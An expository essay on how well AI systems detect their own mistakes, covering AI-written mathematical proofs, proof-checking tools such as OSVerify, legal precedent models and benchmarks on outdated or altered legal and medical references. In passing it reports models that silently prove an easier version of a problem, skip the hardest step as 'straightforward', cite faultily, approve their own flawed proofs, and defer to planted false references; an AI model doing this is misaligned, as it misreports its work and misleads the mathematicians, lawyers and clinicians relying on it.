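AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine mathematicians verified the argument. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes these and several other results from the same year. Models can clearly produce new, sound arguments, but it is less certain how well they can tell them from their unsound ones.

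Research mathematics is the clearest place to look for an answer, because a model cannot find the proof of an open problem in its training data, but experts can later check whether the model's proof works. A proof assistant can also check it, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended theorem. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) cites a related 2025 benchmark that gave models theorems altered to make them false. The best model tested still "proved" about 29% of them.

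### What systems claimed in First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from its authors' own research. The authors posted their unpublished answers in encrypted form and gave everyone a week to work on the problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organizers enforced no rules and graded nothing in this first round, held in February, so the evidence comes from the participants and the experts who read their proofs.

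OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought the proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its view after the organizers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof. OpenAI's staff made these judgments. For some problems they picked the best of several attempts, and they sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after experts had commented. The episode is evidence that a wrong proof can convince informed readers, but the staff's judgments do not measure the model's own confidence.

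Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, was more selective. *RMA* (2026) notes that it released no solution to four of the ten problems, and Liu reports that a majority of assessors accepted its solutions to the other six. Users would want this from any system that can abstain, but ten problems are too few to show that Aletheia does it reliably.

Expert referees helped the organizers grade the later rounds. In the second round, the best of four systems got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The organizers changed the scoring for the third round, whose results came out on October 14, 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could now score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. Kalai and colleagues had proposed such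 penalties to make abstaining worthwhile.

Five systems had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct proofs from ProofCouncil, seven from GPT-6 Astra, four from MerLean, three from Siege and none from Humanize. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and submitted five proofs. Referees counted three of those as correct, so its accuracy was 60% at 50% coverage.

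ProofCouncil failed on only one problem, so it must have solved at least four of the five that Siege declined. Siege may still have been right to decline them, since it might have failed. Siege's two unsuccessful submissions are more informative about whether it can detect its own mistakes. It submitted proofs that the referees did not accept, even though answering risked a penalty and leaving the problems blank did not.

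### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of results, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Many of the proofs had a version in Lean, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could have issues. Liu estimates that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release.

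OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Liu adds that OpenAI had revised another fourteen within days.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but the share of manuscripts that are wrong could be higher, because experts had only days to read them. The 0.4% also doesn't account for selection before publication. If each family answers one problem, more than nine in ten of the problems tried led to no manuscript.

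OpenAI's warning was useful, but it applied to a large group of manuscripts that had no formal check. It did not identify the ones that contained mistakes, so a mathematician who wanted to build on a particular result would still have to read the proof.

### Proposing errors and then validating them

A mathematician who receives hundreds of AI-written proofs needs a filter. Sound proofs of hard results are rare, so the filter must reject very few of them while removing as many bad proofs as possible. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, called OSVerify. They set a limit on false alarms (valid solutions that the tool rejects) and measure how many wrong solutions it catches within that limit.

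OSVerify has four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, unless a part is already simple enough. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, an error proposer receives the problem and the full solution, with an instruction to concentrate on that piece. It lists possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the solution.
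3. An error validator receives one proposed error at a time, again with the problem and the full solution. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial. The program repeats this 16 times and records the share of "substantial" verdicts.
4. The solution's score is the highest share that any of its proposed errors received. The program rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

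Suppose the proposer lists three errors, and the validator labels them substantial in 2, 5 and 14 of the 16 runs. The solution's score is the highest of the three fractions, 14/16 or 0.875, because one fatal error invalidates a proof. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the solution.

The design assumes that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. In a test that supports this, one model's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.68 on whole First Proof solutions and 0.90 on specific proposed errors. The two figures come from different sets of judgments, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much easier it is to confirm a proposed error.

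Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a single judge, which reads the whole solution once, and with voting, which combines 16 such readings. The table gives the results on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, of which 35 were valid. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical case in which 10% of incoming proofs are valid. The calculation assumes that the single judge passes every proof and that each of the other filters has false alarms at the maximum allowed rate of 5%.

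| Method | Wrong solutions caught with no false alarms | With at most 5% | With at most 10% | Proofs an expert reads per valid one found, at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 0% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% | 7.1 |
| OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% | 5.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 4.6 |

The last column uses the formula

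1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)/(*p*(1 − *f*))

where *p* is the share of incoming proofs that are valid, *c* is the share of wrong ones caught, and *f* is the false alarm rate. Even the best filter in the table would leave the expert to read more than three wrong proofs for each valid one.

The single judge scored zero because it rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions, and the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to pass every solution. When the limit rose to 10%, it caught 43.3% of the wrong solutions.

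All the figures in the table come from gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers chose because it was weak, so they are not estimates for today's best systems. The researchers wanted to imitate a situation in which the problems exceed what the checking model can reliably solve. A second weak model, gpt-5-mini, gave similar results at the 5% limit, with 42.6% for voting and 60.0% for OSVerify.

The samples are also small. With 35 valid solutions, a 5% limit allows one false alarm. The same is true of another benchmark, Hard2Verify, which has 37 valid solutions. The researchers used it to test a checker from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which examines a proof in self-contained blocks. With voting, the checker caught none of the wrong solutions when it was allowed no false alarms and 89.6% when it was allowed one. Adding OSVerify's validator raised the two figures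 to 92.6% and 94.4%.

A user would probably do somewhat worse than the table suggests. Nie and colleagues set each threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, but a user has to choose one before knowing which new proofs are valid. A threshold chosen on one set of data does not always work on another, as Zhang and colleagues found with their probes for unanswerable questions.

The trained validator learned from labelled errors in solutions to competition problems. At the 5% limit, training raised the share of wrong solutions caught from 70.4% to 89.6% on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. On First Proof, which the training did not cover, it raised the share only from 58.0% to 62.3%. Confidence training also helped most on questions like those in the training set.

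### Errors that other reviews missed

The developers have also run OSVerify with much stronger models. In one case, Liu and two colleagues had produced an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, caught a mistake that affected three parts of the draft and proposed a repair for each.

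Another manuscript, by Q. Tang, proved a conjecture about two ways of constructing a basis in algebra. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and the coding agent Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error, which also invalidated the proof.

The developers also ran OSVerify on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems in mathematics. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. The faults were in the arguments or statements, and the main conclusions survived revision. Still, these mistakes suggest that withdrawal counts greatly understate how often AI-written papers contain mistakes.

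All of these accounts come from the tool's developers, and Liu co-authored both OSVerify and the Manin proof. The developers chose which cases to describe, and the cases do not show how many false objections OSVerify raised. It does not object to everything, though. It accepted the final proofs of three open statements related to the Langlands program, a large research effort linking number theory and geometry, and experts later confirmed those proofs. OSVerify's success in the Manin case is hard to attribute to a better model, since the reviews that failed used newer models.

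### One model as author and referee

If a model misunderstands something when writing a proof, it may misunderstand the same thing when checking it. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that writes and checks research proofs without human guidance. In early tests, the same model did both jobs in separate calls. The checker had no access to the writer's working, but it tended to reason in the same way and often missed subtle flaws.

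They also noticed that models explained routine steps carefully and at length but skipped over the hardest and most original step with a phrase such as "it is straightforward to verify". Some models made the problem easier, for instance by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier version. Without citation checks, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs were faulty, even with strong models. A fluent proof could therefore be weakest where it went beyond the existing literature.

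QED gives each of these faults its own check. The writer must mark the key original steps. One verifier compares the problem statement word for word with the original, checks the citations and looks for missing parts. A second verifier then checks the logic. In the final tests, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17.

This is good evidence that a model can usefully check its own proofs when the checks are specific enough. But even if one in six accepted proofs were wrong, 17 correct acceptances in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. An and colleagues call their result a false positive rate of zero, but it measures how reliable the acceptances were, not how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

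An experiment by Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, suggests that a different model can also help find mistakes. Their system worked on an open problem in which two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The goal is to find the largest share of erased bits that a code can tolerate, which earlier work had placed between 3/5 and 2/3. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reviewed each claimed solution, and the system would accept one only if all three approved.

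The reviewers received twelve claimed solutions. Google's Gemini approved three, each of which gave the answer as exactly 2/3, and used phrases such as "mathematically rigorous, complete" to describe the work. OpenAI's GPT rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. No expert has ruled on the disputed proofs, so GPT may have been wrong about one of them.

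Ten of the twelve claimed solutions came from a run in which Gemini wrote the proofs and the other two from a run with Claude, so at least one of the three proofs Gemini approved was its own. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of using a second model from the benefit of a second reading or of not letting a model grade its own work.

The system's rejections were even less informative than its approvals, because a rejection could mean either that a reviewer had found the proof wrong or that it had failed to return a readable review. In ten of the twelve reviews, the Claude reviewer returned an error message or output that the program could not read, and the program recorded this as a failure to approve. Because approval had to be unanimous, the proof then could not pass, however good it was, and the operators saw what looked like an ordinary rejection.

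The system also stored some of the reviewers' criticism in its library of accepted facts. A program collected useful lemmas (small proved statements) from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas it stored came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a reviewer's correction of faulty arithmetic, stored without any mention of the argument it refuted, and later attempts could retrieve it as an established result. Xu and colleagues found such lemmas in about 12% of the library's answers to the proof-writing models, but they did not test whether this caused new errors.

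Koren tried a similar division of labour on a problem in economic theory, with Claude Opus 4.8 proposing results and OpenAI's Codex trying to refute them. The pair caught three of its own false claims. A single pass by Claude alone produced the most polished document of the three methods tried, but it had no external check. Koren argues that even careful self-review is inherently limited because a model cannot flag an error it does not detect. The evidence is one worked example, and Koren warns that nobody has verified its mathematics.

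### Checking every step

A stricter approach makes the checker rebuild the argument. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has an agent write out each step of a proof in more detail. The agent must identify whether each fact the step uses comes from earlier in the proof, outside literature or elementary background knowledge. If it flags a step as wrong, it must name the specific flaw and then try to confirm it. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every step.

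Sun tested whether models could find the mistakes in 21 proofs from First Proof, 10 of which were wrong. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the wrong ones. The other two relied on false statements that looked rigorous, in areas of mathematics where the model was weak. An agent that checked the proofs step by step caught all 10, because it had to find support for each outside fact and could not find any for the false ones.

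The agent also rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs, a false alarm rate of 27%, far above the 5% limit in the OSVerify tests. One of these proofs relied on a property that specialists in the field take for granted about a certain kind of group. The agent missed this convention and rejected the proof because the general definition does not guarantee the property. Legal and medical writing also leaves out much that professionals take for granted, so a strict checker could raise many false alarms there too.

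A lenient checker may therefore wrongly accept an unfamiliar statement because it sounds right, while a strict one may wrongly reject it because the proof does not justify it. Sun's test produced only two extra catches and three false alarms, too few to show which trade-off is better, and the answer would depend on how much harm a missed error would do.

### Self-knowledge, computation or independence

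More computation explains only some of the improvement in these systems. Voting improved with more readings and then levelled off in tests with up to 64, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of the verdict the judge already tends to give. OSVerify caught more wrong First Proof solutions than voting at every computing budget tested, even counting the computation used to propose the errors. Extra computation did help once the task was narrower. Raising the number of validation runs from 10 to 30 increased the share of wrong First Proof solutions caught without any false alarm from 38.7% to 56.5%.

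A model can also check its own work. OSVerify's proposer and its untrained validator were the same model, and GPT-5.5 filled both roles in QED's final tests. Separate calls and specific questions seem to provide much of the benefit people hope to get from a second model. A different model may still catch errors the first misses, and GPT's disagreement with Gemini is some evidence for that.

A single model still has blind spots. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify caught 84.7% of the wrong solutions, and training the validator did not raise the figure. Nie and colleagues explain that in roughly 15% of the wrong solutions, the proposer had suggested no fatal error that the validator could confirm, so further validation could not have caught them.

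Self-knowledge has the least support as an explanation. OSVerify and Sun's agent don't use the author's confidence, and they were tested on proofs given to the model to check. Those tests measure how well a model checks proofs, which it could do well without any insight into its own reliability. The problems that Aletheia and Siege left unanswered are closer to evidence of self-knowledge, but there are only nine of them. A better test would give the same wrong proofs to the model that wrote them and to an equally capable one, with the same amount of computation and without telling either model who wrote them.

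Outside mathematics, the validator would need to know more than logic. Given a legal memo on the German tenant's email, a proposer might well object that the rule on signatures could have changed. A validator that had learned only the old rule would probably dismiss the objection.

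## Can a system tell when precedent does not settle a case?

A system that rejects a sound objection because an old rule seems settled wrongly treats its past cases as settling the new one. Law is a good field for studying this mistake because researchers have defined exactly when past decisions settle a new case. A program can apply this definition without estimating probabilities.

### When a past decision forces an outcome

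The definition comes from the reason model, which the philosopher John Horty published in 2011 and developed with the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012). The model describes a case as a set of factors, which are facts that tend to favour one side. When a court decides for the plaintiff, it ranks its reason above all the factors that favour the defendant. Later decisions must be consistent with that ranking. An outcome is forced if the opposite one would contradict the ranking, and the case is open if neither outcome would.

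Suppose there is only one precedent. The plaintiff won for reason p1, although factor d1 favoured the defendant, so the court ranked p1 above d1. The table applies this precedent to four new cases.

| Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | d1 | Forced, plaintiff wins | A win for the defendant would rank d1 above p1 |
| p1, p2 | d1 | Forced, plaintiff wins | The extra factor only helps the plaintiff |
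| p1 | d1, d2 | Open | No court has weighed p1 against d2 |
| p2 | d1 | Open | No court has weighed p2 against d1 |

When d2 is present, a court could rank d2 above p1 and decide for the defendant, or rank p1 above d1 and d2 together and decide for the plaintiff. Neither choice contradicts the precedent. Once the court has decided, its ranking becomes a precedent that settles later cases with the same factors.

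Prakken proved in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that a program can check for a forced outcome with a simple comparison. As long as the precedents do not contradict one another, an outcome is forced exactly when there is a precedent for it whose winning reason is fully present in the new case, and whose losing side had every factor that the same side has now.

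One of Prakken's examples concerns trade secrets. One plaintiff had taken security measures and won against a defendant who had obtained the secret by deception. Another plaintiff lost, although the defendant had bribed an employee. In both cases the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders, which helped the defendant. In the new case, the defendant has also bribed an employee. The plaintiff took security measures but disclosed the secret, and competitors could work it out by taking the product apart.

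Precedent does not settle the new case. It differs from the case the plaintiff won because there was no deception and competitors could reverse-engineer the product. It differs from the case the defendant won because the plaintiff took security measures and the information was not available elsewhere. A program can list these differences, and the list is more useful to a lawyer than a low confidence score.

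The model never extends a precedent beyond the factors a court has weighed, so it does not have to determine where a general rule ends. The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues implies that correct examples alone cannot always reveal where that is.

### Facts that are not on the list

The program can find gaps only among the factors on its list. If nobody has listed d2, a case with p1, d1 and d2 looks identical to the precedent, and the program reports a forced win for the plaintiff. A program built on old German tenancy rulings would make this mistake in 2025 if its factors included "objection sent by email" but not the date.

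Judges rarely name factors in their decisions, so someone has to choose them. Horty and Bench-Capon give the example of a person who has left a job. That description may sometimes be enough, but in other cases the program may need to distinguish a resignation from a dismissal. If both count as "left the job", a precedent about one will seem to settle a case about the other.

The same problem arises with matters of degree. Suppose a plaintiff won after disclosing a secret to ten people, and a new plaintiff has disclosed a secret to 10,000. If the program records only the factor "disclosed to outsiders", the cases match. If it also records the number of people, it can detect that the new plaintiff's position is weaker, so the precedent doesn't settle the case.

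A longer list reduces these misses but leaves more cases open. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that 26 factors allow 2²⁶ possible case descriptions, or about 67 million, so it is too easy to escape a precedent by citing some difference. The reason model only partly solves this problem, by letting a court's reason include only some of the winner's factors. A program that flagged every open case would raise many false alarms over differences that no lawyer would take seriously.

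The proposed remedy is to apply the model to one legal issue at a time, such as whether the plaintiff kept the information secret. If the 26 factors were divided among five issues, with five factors in each of four issues and six in the other, there would be only 192 descriptions to cover across all five. A precedent could then settle one issue even if the rest of the case was new.

Contradictory precedents cause a different failure. Under Prakken's version of the definition, a single contradiction anywhere in the collection forces both outcomes in every case, so the program can no longer identify open cases. Real collections may well contain contradictions. Horty and Bench-Capon cite work showing that a theory can rarely explain every decision in a large collection.

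Even without contradictions, "forced" means only that the precedents require an outcome. A higher court may still overrule them.

### How earlier programs compared cases

Two programs for US trade secrets law, HYPO and CATO, inspired this formal work. HYPO dates from 1987. CATO came later and helped law students practise arguing from cases. Both produced the arguments that good lawyers might make for each side, but neither calculated who should win.

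In CATO, an argument has up to three moves:

1. One side cites a precedent that it would like the court to follow and that shares at least one factor in its favour with the current case.
2. The other side can answer with a precedent that had the opposite outcome.
3. It can also distinguish the cited case, either by pointing to a factor that helped the earlier winner and is now missing, or by pointing to a new factor that favours the other side.

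HYPO also compared matters of degree, such as how many people knew the secret. These programs could therefore show a user why a precedent might not apply, but the user had to decide how much each difference mattered.

Developers of other case-based programs tried to estimate how far users could trust an answer. Cuddihy and Cheetham (1998) patented one method in *System and method for estimating a measure of confidence in a match*, assigned to General Electric. Cheetham and Price (2004) later published *Measures of Solution Accuracy in Case-Based Reasoning Systems*. A program can base its confidence on information it already produces while searching, such as how similar the closest cases are and how many share a solution. If nine of the ten closest cases agree, and answers with that much agreement have been right 90% of the time, the program can report 90% confidence.

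This kind of confidence can stay high even when precedent leaves a case open. A similarity score combines many features, so one decisive difference, like the altered line in the chest pain case, may hardly change it. In the reason model, by contrast, one new factor favoring the side that lost the earlier case is enough to leave the new case open, however much else matches.

### Can language models judge which differences matter?

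A language model reads the full text of a case, so it might notice a relevant fact that nobody has put on a list. It would then have to judge whether that fact justifies not following the precedent. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this judgment using CATO's factors and its diagram of the legal concerns each factor supports.

In their example, a company lost a trade secrets case because it had no security measures. A second company also had none, but the former employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge helps show that the employee had notice of confidentiality, and the first company had no evidence of notice. The difference is therefore significant, but it would not be if the first company had lost despite other good evidence of notice.

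The researchers generated pairs of cases with four factors each and gave six models 253 questions on each of three tasks. The models had to list the differences that weakened the precedent, judge the role of one difference, and find all the significant differences. A program that applied the formal rules supplied the right answers. Every model scored 100% on the first task. The table shows accuracy on the other two and how many more tokens the models used for reasoning when they were wrong than when they were right.

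| Model | Judging one difference | Finding all significant ones | Extra tokens when wrong, one difference | Extra tokens when wrong, all differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% | 45% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% | −1% | −6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 79% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 30% | 0% | – | – |

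The scores for finding all significant differences are low partly because one missing or extra item made the whole list wrong. If a pair had four differences and a model judged each as accurately as in the single-difference task, Qwen3 with reasoning would get about 38% of the lists right, close to its actual 34%. GPT-5 would get about 72% right, but it got only 23%. GPT-5 seems to have had trouble applying the rules to a whole case, even though it could apply them to one difference.

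Zhang and colleagues report that models consistently reason at greater length when their answers are wrong, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite on both tasks. Long reasoning could still be a sign that GPT-5's answer is wrong. However, the averages do not show how well reasoning length would separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the extra length may reflect harder questions.

These models date from 2025, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. The test also gave the models the factors and the rules for weighing them. A model working from an ordinary court file would first have to find the relevant facts.

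### Changed rules and missing provisions

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested whether models could tell which law applied and whether they had enough legal information. The questions came from Korean judgments and legal consultations, and each had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

In 100 of the questions, the model read a summary of a judgment and a description of a change in the law. It then chose when the illegal act and the trial would have to take place for a similar conclusion to be possible. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored 60% when the new rule applied but only 5% when the old rule did. A score so far below chance suggests that it was systematically applying the new rule. At its high setting, it scored 77% under the new rule and 49% under the old. Gemini 3 Flash did better, with 82% and 72% at its low setting.

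Huang and colleagues found a similar preference for current law in Chinese cases. The German tenant's case poses the opposite problem, since a model may have been trained only on the old rule. Describing the amendment to the model would help in that case, but these results suggest that the model might then also apply the new rule to older disputes.

Another 279 questions tested whether a model could recognize that it lacked a necessary provision. The model received some statutory provisions and had to choose the additional one that the question required, or answer that it needed no more. When GPT-5's reasoning setting was raised from minimal to low, its accuracy rose from 88% to 97% on complete sets of provisions but fell from 72% to 65% on sets that were relevant but incomplete. The contrast was larger between two versions of Qwen3-30B, with the reasoning version scoring 88% on complete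 sets and 65% on incomplete ones, and the ordinary version scoring 33% and 76%.

More reasoning therefore seems to have reduced false alarms but increased misses. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed when the set contained none of the necessary provisions, so the problem was specific to sets that contained part of the answer. Jung and colleagues suspect that such provisions lead the model to fill in the rest from memory. Adding unrelated Chinese legal text to the prompt improved GPT-5's accuracy on incomplete sets by up to 4.4% at the low setting, while random characters made almost no difference. This is only indirect evidence for their explanation. Gemini 3 Flash also did slightly better on incomplete sets with more reasoning, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

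In the last 100 questions, models had to identify why courts had begun to decide an issue differently. At the low setting, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 90% of the changes that came from new or invalidated legislation, but only 45% of those that came from a court reversing its own precedent. GPT-5 scored 71% and 54%, respectively. Jung and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Li Zhang, Jaromir Savelka and Kevin Ashley, in which models struggled to identify overruled precedents even when the text explicitly stated the overruling.

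### Misleading references in law and medicine

A document search can give a model a rule it lacks, but it can also supply an outdated or false one. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared how models handle this in law and medicine. For law, they used 1,127 questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used MedQA, a set of exam questions that describe patients.

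Each model answered without references, then with accurate ones, and then with altered ones. The altered legal texts changed details such as dates, exceptions and which rule took priority. The altered medical texts changed details such as symptoms, test results and how a disease works. The prompt allowed the model to disregard any material that seemed incomplete or misleading. The table gives accuracy for four of the seven models.

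| Model | Law: none | Law: accurate | Law: altered | Medicine: none | Medicine: accurate | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

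Gemini answered about 87% of the medical questions correctly without references and about 19% correctly with altered references. On at least 68% of the questions, it therefore switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the false material. A hospital system that retrieves a faulty guideline could fail in the same way, but these references were designed to mislead, so the rates do not apply to ordinary searches.

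Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more vulnerable to false authority in law than in medicine, but their results clearly support this only for the two gpt-oss models. When given altered references, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, and five fell further below their unaided scores in medicine than in law.

Accurate references helped far more in law, as expected, since the researchers designed the legal questions to require the source documents. That design also gave a model little reason to doubt a false date in one of those documents. On questions about implied repeal, where a new act displaces an old one without explicitly repealing it, Gemini's accuracy was 98.8% with accurate documents and 4.7% with altered ones. To catch such a change, a system would usually need to compare the document with an official, dated copy.

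### When experts disagree

All these tests have an answer key, but competent judges may disagree about a case that precedent does not settle. *CALRK-Bench* excludes controversial questions by design, so it cannot show whether models recognize them. Researchers who include such questions have to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

The simplest way to judge a model's answer is to compare it with the court's decision. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Across three prompts, the model agreed with the court in 77% to 82% of cases. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, so the model's best result was one case better.

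Three law students also compared the model's reasoning with the court's. They rated it most thorough when the prompt set out an expert's step-by-step method, with an average of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 3.95 for a basic prompt. Yet the expert's method was less accurate, at 77%. The difference in accuracy means little with so few cases, but it illustrates why agreement with the court is a poor measure of reasoning. Raina and colleagues note that a model may disagree with the court because the case is ambiguous or because the model lacks context that the judges had.

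Another standard is how the judges voted. According to Jung and colleagues, Shanshan Xu and colleagues used split votes at the same court to test whether models recognize disagreement. If four of seven judges find a violation, a model that puts the probability of a violation at 57% matches the split. A model that answers "no violation" disagrees with the court but agrees with three of its judges.

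Once someone has listed a case's factors, a program can apply Horty's model before the court rules to check whether precedent settles the case. If neither outcome would conflict with precedent, the case is open, and the system should report that.

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a model is 95% confident of a violation in an open case, and the court finds one by four votes to three. The model predicted the outcome correctly, but it was far more certain than the judges as a group and did not report that precedent left the question open.

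## How much should a flag, or its absence, count?

A lawyer who gets an answer without a flag still has to decide whether to check it. The decision depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors it flags, and what share of its correct answers it flags. All three rates can change when the cases are new.

### The same flag on familiar and novel cases

In an invented example, a system gets 5% of 1,000 familiar cases wrong. It flags 80% of its errors and 5% of its right answers. On 1,000 novel cases, it gets 40% wrong, and it flags 40% of its errors and 10% of its right answers.

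| | Familiar cases | Novel cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong and unflagged (misses) | 10 | 240 |
| Right and flagged (false alarms) | 47.5 | 60 |
| Right and unflagged | 902.5 | 540 |
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 46% | 73% |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 1.1% | 31% |

On novel cases, nearly three flags in four mark a real error, while on familiar cases slightly more than half are false alarms. The absence of a flag is much less reassuring on novel cases, where nearly one unflagged answer in three is wrong, compared with about one in 91 on familiar cases.

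A flag is more likely to be correct on the novel cases than on the familiar ones, even though the system is worse at flagging there, because errors are much more common. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by the share of errors flagged divided by the share of right answers flagged. That factor is 16 for the familiar cases and only 4 for the novel ones. But the odds of an error before anyone looks at the flag rise from 5:95 to 40:60, which is nearly 13 times as high and more than makes up for the weaker flag. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.21 in the familiar cases and by 0.67 in the novel ones, so on a novel case it is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

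Better flagging would solve only part of the problem. If the system flagged 80% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones on novel cases, as it does on familiar ones, 12% of its unflagged answers would still be wrong, because it makes many more errors on novel cases.

The error rate across all unflagged answers can also look acceptable when a few novel cases account for most of the misses. If 50 cases in 1,000 are novel, only 2.4% of all unflagged answers are wrong, but those 50 cases produce 12 of the 21.5 expected misses.

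### Estimating the rates for new cases

An organization can usually fill in the first column of the table from its own records, but not the second. Filling in the second column requires new cases with known right answers, and by the time the organization has many of those, that kind of case is no longer new.

If staff check only flagged answers in everyday use, they will find false alarms but never the errors the system failed to flag. To find those, someone has to check a large random sample of unflagged answers. If 300 of them contain no errors, the organization can be fairly confident that the true error rate among unflagged answers is below 1%, but only for the mix of cases in the sample.

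A developer can test how a model handles new kinds of case by keeping some kinds out of training. In one version of their experiment, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini only to give a confidence figure for each answer. Its calibration error was 0.04 to 0.08 on new questions of the kinds used in training, but 0.18 to 0.20 on misconceptions, medicine and law, which they had held out. On misconceptions, the error had been 0.10 before training. A developer who tested only familiar kinds of question would have seen a clear success and missed that the training didn't help on the held-out kinds.

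Cases that arose after the training data ended are a second source. Prior and colleagues used this approach when they wrote questions about amended German provisions. ChatGPT-5.1 never abstained on these questions, so it flagged none of its errors, and 60% of its answers were wrong. Such a test goes out of date, because the next model may have the amendments in its training data.

A developer can also plant errors and count how many the system reports. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, put five errors into each of 30 pieces of AI-written work (code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts). Misses are easy to count because the researcher knows where the planted errors are. False alarms are harder to count, because a reported error that wasn't planted may still be real. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones a system makes itself.

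While auditing the records, Song also found that 14 of the 900 review sessions had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and that the original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing. In daily use, the same error would make an unreviewed answer look like one that had passed review. A system should therefore record whether each check finished, as well as what it found.

Misses and false alarms need separate scores, wherever the test cases come from. On the familiar cases above, Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments scored 94.25% overall, but a flag that never went off would have scored 95%.

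### Right once, wrong on a close variant

A system may handle one version of a case correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

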